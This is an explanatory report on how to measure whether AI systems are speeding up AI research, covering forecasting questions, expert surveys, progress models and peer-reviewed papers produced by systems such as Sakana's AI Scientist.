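# Measuring whether AI systems are contributing to AI research: AI-written papers, AI-written software and researchers' dependence on AI

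## What it means for AI to contribute to AI research

AI research is the work of developing and improving AI systems. It includes ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs (the long computations that turn data into a working model) and analysis of the results. People in the industry usually say "AI R&D", for research and development, which means much the same as AI research. Automating AI research means using AI to do any of this work, from a single task to the whole process.

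As of December 2026, there is no serious doubt that AI systems contribute to AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. AI systems also do a growing share of the research itself. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of Anthropic's work had reached the level "AI collaborates" or higher by August on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). It is still unclear how much all this adds and whether it makes AI progress faster. Those questions are easy to confuse because "AI contributes to AI research" can mean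 several things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

### The stages of the work

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted their tasks into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use a similar sequence and ask what AI could do at each stage. The work runs roughly as follows, with writing code as a separate stage.

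1. Choosing ideas: AI could suggest techniques worth trying and predict which of them will work.
2. Designing experiments: AI could draft the plan and generate the data that the experiment needs.
3. Writing code: AI could write the programs, test them and find the bugs.
4. Running experiments: AI could watch jobs that run across many machines and repair the ones that fail.
5. Analysing results: AI could plot the outcomes and pick out patterns across many runs.
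6. Writing up: AI could draft the paper or internal report and check it against the results.

The stages call for different skills. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, matches them to the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and look for efficiency gains. Research scientists propose hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get compute (time on the company's computing hardware).

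Owen's interviewees all expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on engineering. They were right about the order, but even the optimists seem to have underestimated the pace. Two of the eight predicted that within five years AI agents (systems that carry out long series of steps on their own, with tools such as a code editor) would run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. A little over two years later, the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

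AI's effect on the pace of research depends on which stages it covers, because a stage that stays slow delays the whole project. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time and AI reduces that time to zero. Projects then take half as long, and further advances in coding cannot shorten them. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI automates coding and the running of experiments, but the work AI cannot do limits overall progress.

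### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that AI contributes to AI research may mean that AI can do a research task in a test, that researchers use it for the task, that they produce more, that they depend on it, or that AI capabilities improve faster as a result. Each of these can happen without leading to the next. An imaginary team of ten researchers at an AI company illustrates why. Their job is to find ways to train a language model with less computation.

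A model can be capable of useful work without being used for it. Suppose a new model solves 90 of 100 standard debugging problems, each of which would take a skilled engineer hours, but a team of ten at an AI company works as before. The team's code runs to millions of lines that are new to the model, its bugs arrive without a tidy description, and the company's security rules keep the model off the training machines. Toner and colleagues point out that real benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) also contain few "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions and no clear mark of success, because clean tasks are easier to specify and score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation non-profit METR, finds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

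Suppose the security rules change and the model now writes nearly all of the team's code. AI's share of the code is close to 100%, but the team finishes no more experiments each month than before, because its ten members now spend the hours they used to spend typing on reading and fixing the model's code. This is plausible, since Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases.

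After a while the checking gets quicker and the team completes twice as many experiments a month. Such a factor is usually called an uplift, and to interpret it one needs to know which quantity increased. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as before. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to estimate what eight times the code implies for a researcher's whole output, of which coding is only a part. Every model in the note gave an uplift of more than two, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

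Dependence is how much the work would suffer if the AI tools disappeared now, which is different from how much the tools have added. A team could produce twice as much with AI and yet not depend on it, if most of the gain came from a single job. Suppose a model spent two weeks in spring rebuilding the software that queues and restarts the team's experiments. If the team lost access to the model in summer, that software would still run, and the team would keep most of its gain.

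Researchers can also depend heavily on a model that has not increased their output. By the end of the months when the model wrote the code and output stayed flat, nobody on the team knew the code in detail. As a result, without the model the ten would have finished fewer experiments than they did before they first used it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors.

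Finally, even if the ten produce more and cannot do without AI, the company's models won't necessarily improve faster. Experiments need compute, and if the company already has more good ideas than it has compute to test, new ideas will add to the backlog.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple way to quantify AI's contribution to AI research. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of training computation the old methods would have needed for the same result. Effective compute is the product of actual training computation and the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these two inputs matter about equally and combines them in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard form in economics. Under this assumption, speeding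 up labour alone speeds up the improvement of methods only by the square root of that factor.

If all the researchers at the imagined company work four times as fast while its compute grows as before, its methods improve twice as fast (the square root of four). If better methods and bigger training runs used to contribute equally to growth, half of that growth has doubled and the other half is unchanged, so the total is 1.5 times what it was. A fourfold uplift in labour therefore gives a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that AI capabilities improve 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as they would without it.

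Even a factor of 1.5 would be hard to sustain, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each later one takes more work. Cotra infers a labour uplift of perhaps ten, with wide uncertainty, from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Weighting labour and experiments equally is a simplification. If experiments matter more than labour, the same uplift produces less progress.

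### Why forecasters care

Unlike most research, AI research might produce systems that can do research themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that this argument assumes the step can repeat, with each system building the next.

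The current version of the argument does not require AI that outperforms people at everything. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that get better at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The loop could run quickly when the improvements are in software, because a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

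Several frictions could slow AI progress. Compute and data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time. A training run, for example, can last three months or more. Researchers have analyzed diminishing returns the most. Each improvement adds to the automated workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find, and researchers express the balance between these effects as a number, *r*, the "returns to research effort". If *r* is below 1, progress slows over time even after AI has taken over all the research. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

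Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The assumption that "nothing else got in the way" matters a lot. The limited data suggest that software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed so much that new evidence may not reconcile their views. Some of them see a task that AI cannot yet do as a lasting barrier, while others expect better tools to make it possible soon.

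The loop is commonly called recursive self-improvement, but sources define the term differently. AISI applies it to the full automation of the process, with no human intervention. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also includes cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress, or in which the gains soon fade. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet", referring to a system that designs its own successor unaided. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which falls well short of a system that needs no people.

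### Why outsiders see so little

A handful of companies hold most of the evidence on whether the feedback loop between AI systems and AI research has begun. They often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose how they divide their compute or what their experiments find. Toner and colleagues say the public record depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary" disclosures. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the reporting that governments require either covers internal research use poorly or doesn't specify which indicators a company must report. Anthropic concedes the point in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it offers some figures about itself as a partial remedy.

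Even outside evaluators who are given access to a company's internal evidence can publish only some of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw a good deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but must take many of the reasons on trust. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so full disclosure would not have settled everything.

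The five claims differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can test the capabilities of a public model, but not those of a model that a company keeps for itself. Evidence of use, output and dependence comes mainly from what companies publish and what their staff say when asked. Faster progress becomes visible when better models come out, months after the work that produced them, and outsiders must then work out how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from additional compute. These difficulties make it appealing to use proxies, which are easy to observe and stand in for what one wants to know. Examples are a scientific paper written entirely by AI and a researcher's answer to a survey. The paper is evidence of capability and the survey answer is evidence of dependence, but neither measures how fast AI is improving.

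## How forecasters turn the claim into a question that can be settled

"AI is helping to build AI" is too vague to forecast, because people would disagree about when it became true. Forecasters therefore choose a milestone, a public event with a clear date that they treat as a sign of the larger change. They also write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer to a question is yes, no or a particular date. On the platform Metaculus, forecasters state probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On prediction markets such as Manifold, they trade shares that pay out if the event happens, so the price of a share serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

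Writing precise rules takes a lot of work. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasters can skip this work, but each will then answer a slightly different question. For example, the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI.

Sempere's essay accompanies a list of several hundred questions about AI. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb Research, drew up the list in 2023, and Sempere completed it. The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy paid for it because it wanted more accurate models of future AI progress. Many of the questions are about chips, laws or the risk of catastrophe, but a few are about AI's role in research, or about products that might serve as a proxy for that role.

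### The parts of a resolution rule

A complete rule for settling a question has six parts: an event, a threshold for AI's share of the work, a gatekeeper or scale of use, a source of proof, a deadline and a judge. Four questions from the list show how many of these parts can be missing. The last column is an inference, since the list rarely names a source of proof.

| Event | AI's share | Gatekeeper or scale | Date | Likely proof |
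|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app goes on sale in Google's or Apple's store | A language model wrote all the code | The store, with no minimum number of users | Open | The developer's records |
| A scientific textbook comes out, perhaps free online | "AI written", with no percentage | None, but it must be "high quality" | Open | The publisher's word and expert readers |
| A leading laboratory trains a model with a new learning algorithm | An AI model invented the algorithm | A training run at least ten times the size of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model | 2026 or 2029 | The company |
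| US university laboratories use AI to propose theories and design experiments to test them | Any use, at least once a year | 30% of laboratories | Open | A survey |

The list's makers rated questions for importance from one star to three, and all four of these got two.

An app going on sale is a good event for a forecasting question because the store is public and the date is easy to establish. A company can adopt a new learning algorithm (the procedure by which a model adjusts itself to its training data) without telling anyone, so a question about that would be hard to settle.

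The threshold is harder to set. If "all the code" means every character, an app doesn't qualify if a developer corrects one line by hand. Even if AI writes all the code, the developer may have chosen the features, written pages of instructions and tested every version. For questions about automating labour in general, the list's makers instead measure how far the human hours needed to produce the same output, or a close substitute, have fallen since 2023. Suppose an app would have taken 400 hours to write by hand, and a developer spends 100 hours directing a model that writes every line. By this measure, AI has automated 75% of the work.

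A question can rely on a gatekeeper, such as a journal or an app store, to check quality so that the judge doesn't have to. App stores have low standards, and anyone can post a book online without any check, which is why the textbook question needs the words "high quality". In Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published in a top 50* (2022), the gatekeeper is a scientific journal near the top of a published ranking. But if the leading journals refused AI-written work, the answer would stay at no however good the papers became.

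The evidence needed to settle a question may be private or may stop being available. The list defines a laboratory as "leading" if, in the past two years, it has done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time. Sempere concedes that this depends on good public data about the largest training runs, which may not exist in future. Companies may also disclose results late. If a company used an AI-invented algorithm in November 2026 and announced it the following spring, a question that closes at the end of 2026 needs to specify whether the date of use or the date of announcement counts.

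Outsiders can test whether AI is contributing to AI research in three main ways. They can look for research papers and review articles written by AI, for software written entirely by AI, or for surveys in which researchers say they could not work without AI. Peer review can hold papers to a demanding standard, but it is hard to prove how much of a paper AI produced. Software can often be released without serious review. A survey result is easy to verify once it is published, but its meaning depends on how the questions were worded and who answered them.

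### Who decides

Even careful rules have to be applied by someone to cases their writers did not foresee. Many of the list's questions rely on a "resolution council", a panel that would investigate and give its best estimate. The 30% of university laboratories is one of the quantities the council would have to estimate.

An earlier panel of AI researchers had volunteered to rule on questions for any forecasting project that asked. One purpose was to settle questions about what AI could do if someone tried. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program would learn to play Othello better than any person, purely by playing against itself. If the methods existed by 2020 but nobody had applied them to Othello, the forecast would be wrong on a strict reading, even though the forecaster was right about the technology. A panel could rule on the more interesting question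 of whether a serious attempt would have succeeded.

The drawback of a panel is that forecasters must predict its opinion as well as the event. A panel also can't supply missing facts, such as how many university laboratories use AI to propose theories, unless someone asks the laboratories. The list separates questions fit for a tournament from questions that nobody could settle with reasonable effort, but its makers admit that the dividing line is "fairly arbitrary".

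### Asking experts when a task becomes feasible

Expert surveys also try to separate what AI can do from what people choose to do with it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues the year before. The survey covered 39 tasks, and each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible for AI, giving three pairs of a year and a probability for each task. A task counted as "feasible" once a well-resourced laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

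Several tasks come close to AI research. In one, an AI system gets a one-sentence instruction to download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it further) to improve its score on a benchmark chosen beforehand. In others, it replicates a published machine-learning study, or carries out a new study and writes a paper good enough for a leading conference. In a software task, it works from a set of specifications to build a website that takes payments. The AI must do each task "without more input from humans", which is a clearer threshold than "AI written" because everything after the instruction has to be the AI's work.

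The respondents gave at least even odds that fine-tuning a model and building the payment site would be feasible by 2028. Both forecasts have held up, since AI agents of the kind AISI describes, which write code and carry out experiments, can do either task in 2026. But the respondents expected the machine-learning paper to be more than ten years away, along with the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

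The mathematics forecast was much too late. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A strict judge might still question whether it met the condition "without more input from humans", because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

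Grace had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The writer Scott Alexander graded both in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. He found that the 352 experts surveyed in 2016 had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, while those surveyed in 2022 had given dates that were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached by then.

That last count is weaker evidence against the 2022 experts than it looks, because the earliest date at which they gave any milestone even odds was 2024, so in June 2023 none of their forecasts could yet have proved too early. Stronger evidence is that they predicted future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. A poker program, Pluribus, had beaten top players in 2019, yet the experts expected AI to reach that level in 2027. ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected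 them to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that many experts name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years further into the future.

The wording of a question can also change the answer a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they named years and asked how likely this was by then, the combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Another group of respondents, asked about occupations, put the full automation of the AI researcher's job later than the survey's overall date for machines that outdo people at every task, and those two forecasts can't sensibly both be right.

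Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, so selection effects matter too. In a check on random samples, the share of people who worked in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents. The survey therefore underrepresented the people best placed to see AI companies automate their own research.

### Questions about AI that designs AI

In a literal sense, AI started designing other AI years ago, so asking directly when it will do so is no better than using proxies. In neural architecture search, a program tries many designs for a neural network and keeps the ones that work best. One of the list's questions is about when a network designed this way will lead a standard image-recognition test and come near the top of a language test. Commenters on that question point out that EfficientNet, a well-known image-recognition network, already came from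 such a search.

EfficientNet didn't start a feedback loop, because a network that recognises images cannot search for better networks. The phrase "AI designs AI" leaves out the step that forecasters care about, in which the new system is better at designing the next one. Commenters suggest measuring how much a new method reduces the computation needed for the same result. This measure is close to effective compute, and it shows how large an improvement is whether or not AI designed a whole network.

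Traders on Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024) bet on when AI will reach a more modest milestone, "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. By the market creator's criteria, the model should be able to turn a paper into rough working code, try out settings for an existing model and compare two models without elementary mistakes, such as testing a model on its training data. It need not invent new algorithms, make code run faster or manage complicated training across many machines. The creator warns that the decision will be somewhat subjective and will depend on whether one could use the model instead of hiring an intern.

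These rules are concrete, but they exclude most of the work that would improve a company's next model. A yes would show that AI can do a junior engineer's routine tasks. Whether this speeds up research depends on how much those tasks were slowing it down, which the market doesn't measure.

### What a milestone does to a belief

The value of a milestone depends on how much more likely it is if the larger change is happening than if it isn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses. On the "fast" hypothesis, AI will at least double the pace of AI progress within three years, and on the "slow" hypothesis it won't. Then:

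(odds of fast after the event) = (odds of fast before it) × (probability of the event if fast ÷ probability of the event if slow)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the event hardly changes the odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster initially gives fast a 30% probability (odds of 3 to 7) and considers two milestones that might occur in the coming year. The first is that an app with entirely AI-written code appears in a public store. The second is that a leading company uses a learning algorithm invented by AI to train its largest model.

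| Milestone | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Belief in fast after a yes | Belief in fast after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written app | 98% | 90% | 32% | 8% |
| AI-invented algorithm | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

The app is almost certain to appear either way. Its likelihood ratio is 98 ÷ 90, or about 1.09, so a yes raises the forecast by only two points. A no would cut the forecast to 8%, but the forecaster puts the chance of a no below 8%. The algorithm has a likelihood ratio of 6, so a yes turns odds of 3 to 7 into 18 to 7, or a probability of 72%.

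So an impressive event can give a forecaster little new information. If everyone already expected AI to write a whole app, the forecaster had already taken that into account. The same event would have been much stronger evidence in 2016, when it would have been surprising unless AI was advancing quickly.

Good questions are hard to find. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for "cruxes", questions whose answers would bring two groups closer together. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and the forecasts of a typical pair drawn from them differed by 22.7 percentage points. One of the best cruxes is expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%, when it is resolved in 2030. Questions about AI research may narrow disagreements more, because the disputed outcome is nearer, but a single milestone is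 unlikely to resolve one.

### How milestones mislead

A false positive occurs when a question resolves yes even though the change that the milestone stands for hasn't happened. In the hypothetical example, suppose a lenient judge accepts any claim that AI "invented" an algorithm, and such a claim appears in half of the cases where no AI system really did. The probability of a yes then rises from 60% to 80% if fast is true and from 10% to 55% if slow is true. A yes now raises the forecaster's probability that fast is true from 30% to only 38%, instead of 72%.

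A false negative occurs when the change comes but the milestone doesn't register it. In AI research, the obvious cause is secrecy. Suppose the judge is strict again, but only one in three real uses of an AI-invented algorithm becomes public. The probability of a yes falls to 20% if the change has come and about 3% if it hasn't. The ratio is still 6, so a yes is as informative as before. But a no now lowers the forecast only from 30% to 26%, because when companies can hide the evidence, a no is likely in either case.

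Milestones can also miss a change when the work itself takes a new form. Sempere observes that portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. Similarly, an AI company might speed up its research by running thousands of cheap automated experiments where its scientists used to run a few well-chosen ones, without ever building a system that does a research scientist's job as it exists today. The answer to a question about whether AI had replaced the scientist would still be no.

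Some answers arrive too late to be useful. Peer review takes months, and surveys often come out once a year or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a scenario in which the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half. An annual survey would produce one or two results in that time. Earlier signs, such as benchmark scores, are usually less closely connected to the pace of research.

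People may also deliberately try to make a question resolve yes. A question about the "first" AI-written app needs only one example, and anyone can spend a weekend trying to produce it, including a trader who has bet on yes. As more people try, the probability of a yes approaches 100% under both hypotheses, and the event becomes weaker evidence. Companies also have an incentive to do this, since claiming that their AI invented something is good publicity.

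Forecasters can make a question harder to game by requiring more users than a stunt would attract, such as 100,000 paying customers for the app. But the question then takes longer to settle, and the answer depends partly on how well the developer markets the app, which has nothing to do with AI research.

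## Research papers written by AI

A research paper covers every stage of AI research, from choosing an idea to writing up the results, and science already judges papers through peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and recommend whether to publish it. The leading outlets in machine learning are three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on one theme with lower standards for acceptance. A claim that AI has written a peer-reviewed paper can therefore mean different things, depending on the venue and on how much people helped.

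The best-documented case is the AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Oxford. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the system.

### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

The AI Scientist is a program that calls existing language models in a set order and passes each stage's results to the next. In the version Lu and colleagues describe, a person supplies a broad topic. OpenAI's o3 then proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and GPT-4o inspects the graphs.

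The system first writes short proposals, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It then searches a database of scientific papers and drops any proposal that is too similar to published work.

The system experiments in four steps: it builds a minimal working version, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then changes or removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. Within each step it writes several versions of the code and runs them in parallel, for at most an hour each. If a version crashes or produces an unreadable graph, the system marks it as faulty and may try to repair it. It may try to improve the versions that work. At the end of each step, a language model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next.

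The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and graphs. It runs up to 20 rounds of literature searches to find work to cite.

Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers that ICLR had already judged. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024, compared with 66% for one human committee predicting another's decisions. But the Automated Reviewer was much more lenient, accepting 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while a human committee accepted 17% of those that another committee had rejected. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers, and its scores rose steadily as the team put newer language models into the system, but the scores are a poor guide to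 whether any one paper is good enough to publish.

### The peer-review test

The team therefore also submitted three papers to human reviewers at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on how deep learning falls short of expectations in practice. The organisers and ICLR's leadership had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

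One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand, because it didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for AI-written papers.

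The paper reports a negative result, which suited a workshop devoted to such results. The AI Scientist tried to improve a small neural network that learns to evaluate arithmetic expressions. It added a penalty that discouraged the network's representation of its input from changing much from one step to the next. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it didn't help and sometimes made the network worse.

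The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If each of three papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets in. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who wasn't involved, likewise said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into such a workshop.

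People also chose which ideas and experimental runs to use and which finished drafts to submit, though they didn't edit the code, results or text of the three papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* paper, gives the number of candidates from which the team picked one at each stage.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental runs | Complete drafts | Outcome |
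|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic network | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Passed |
| Mislabelled training data | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Fell short |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Fell short |

The team had 37 drafts and submitted three, of which one passed review. The team argues that the selection only saved money, since the system would have written the successful paper anyway. That is a fair argument if the question is whether AI can ever write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often AI can. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, states that the team did not set out to measure the success rate. Recognising a good draft is also part of a researcher's job, and people did that here.

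The team concluded that one of the papers met the standard of a workshop and none met that of the main conference. In the successful paper's code, the team found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the results unreliable. The paper credited the type of network it studied to the wrong inventors. It was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the reviewer who gave it a 7 misidentified that part. The reviewers mainly complained that the idea needed more justification and the experiments were narrow.

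Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that the papers were "okay but not great" and that the system's ideas were better than its execution. One of its proposals closely resembled a study that a human team later published in a physics journal. According to Yamada and colleagues, the human team carried out the idea more effectively.

### Papers at larger venues

The company Intology made a stronger claim about its system, Zochi. In *Zochi publishes a paper*, Intology announced that the main proceedings of ACL 2025, the leading conference on language processing, had accepted Zochi's paper. The company described this as passing peer review "independently". But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that people helped to prepare the manuscript, checked the work internally and answered the reviewers.

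Whether Zochi's paper counts as "written by AI" depends on how strictly one defines the term. The experts Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 expected AI to need more than ten years to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference "without more input from humans". Zochi doesn't meet that condition, but within two years it came much closer than the forecast suggested.

A third company, Autoscience, has a system called Carl. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reported that ICLR 2025 workshops had accepted three of Carl's four submissions and then accepted a full-length paper that needed only small human edits to citations and formatting. Yamada and colleagues, who work on a competing system, object that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and that Carl had used a "Tiny Papers" track with lower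 standards than an ordinary workshop. Neither Carl nor Zochi is openly available, so outsiders can't determine how much of the work each system did.

The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, avoided part of this problem by requiring that AI do most of the work on each paper and that the paper explain how people and AI had divided it. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reported that 48 of 314 submissions were accepted. One of the three award-winning papers simulated a job marketplace, and another examined whether lower towing fees in San Francisco helped people recover their vehicles.

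The 15% acceptance rate at Agents4Science is hard to compare with ICLR's 32%. Under the Agents4Science rules, AI reviewers scored every submission, and human experts then assessed only the papers with the highest scores. The submissions also differed, since few researchers would send their best work to an experimental conference. One expert quoted by Scimex noted that the papers with the fewest references also had the lowest share of references that could be verified.

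### Forecasts and the rules on authorship

Forecasters have mostly asked whether an AI will appear on a paper's list of authors, because anyone can check the list. *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), a market on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, would resolve yes if NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR published a paper before 2026 that "lists an AI as an author". Preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, didn't count. The market resolved no.

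That result is much less informative than it looks. Zochi's paper was at a conference that didn't count, and Sakana's team had withdrawn its paper. The market also opened on 17 June 2025, after the submission deadlines for that year's three main conferences, so even a much better AI scientist released the next day would have made almost no difference to the result.

Metaculus has a longer-running version of the question and two related ones. The table shows how the forecasts had moved by June 2026.

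| Question | Earlier forecast | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR publish a paper "with an AI as an author" before 2028? | 80% (September 2025) | 63% |
| When will a top-50 scientific journal first publish an "AI-written" paper? | June 2029 (January 2025) | November 2027 |
| When will *Annals of Mathematics* have a computer program "listed as an author"? | May 2030 (January 2025) | December 2028 |

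The Metaculus forecast for *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*, to which 118 people contributed, was 80% in September 2025 and fell over the next nine months. Some decline is normal as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. If the chance of a yes had stayed the same from month to month, the forecast would have fallen to about 66% by June, close to the actual figure. So forecasters seem to have thought that a yes in any given month was no more likely than before, even though AI models had quickly become much better. This makes sense if they believed that the conferences' rules were the main obstacle.

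The rules are an obstacle. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. The publication ethics policy of ACL, the association behind the conference that accepted Zochi's paper, defines an author as "any person" named in the authors field. Such rules make sense because somebody has to answer for the work if it turns out to be wrong. But they also mean that a question about listed authors measures policy as well as the ability of AI systems.

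The journal question asks for an "AI-written" paper and doesn't mention the list of authors. In January 2025 the median date on Metaculus was more than four years away, and by June 2026 it was less than a year and a half away. The wording can't fully explain this change, because the forecast for *Annals of Mathematics* also moved earlier than its January 2025 date, and that question requires an AI to be a listed author. By June 2026 only 23 people had answered the journal question and 32 the *Annals* question, so small changes in either forecast mean little.

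An authorship test can also count papers to which AI contributed little. Manifold's *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written by* mentions a December 2022 preprint that credited ChatGPT as an author. The study tested ChatGPT on the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT was then a few weeks old and far from able to run a research project.

In mathematics, the same contribution can now lead to different author lists. Quanta Magazine's "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. If models from the two companies proved equally good theorems, a question about whether an AI is a listed author could resolve yes for Anthropic's theorem and no for OpenAI's.

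Some forecasters have tried to measure AI's contribution without relying on author lists. In Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper*, they predicted whether Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, would publish a paper before 2028 acknowledging that AI had solved one of its results. The market resolved yes in November 2025, although Kalshi's authorship market for that year resolved no.

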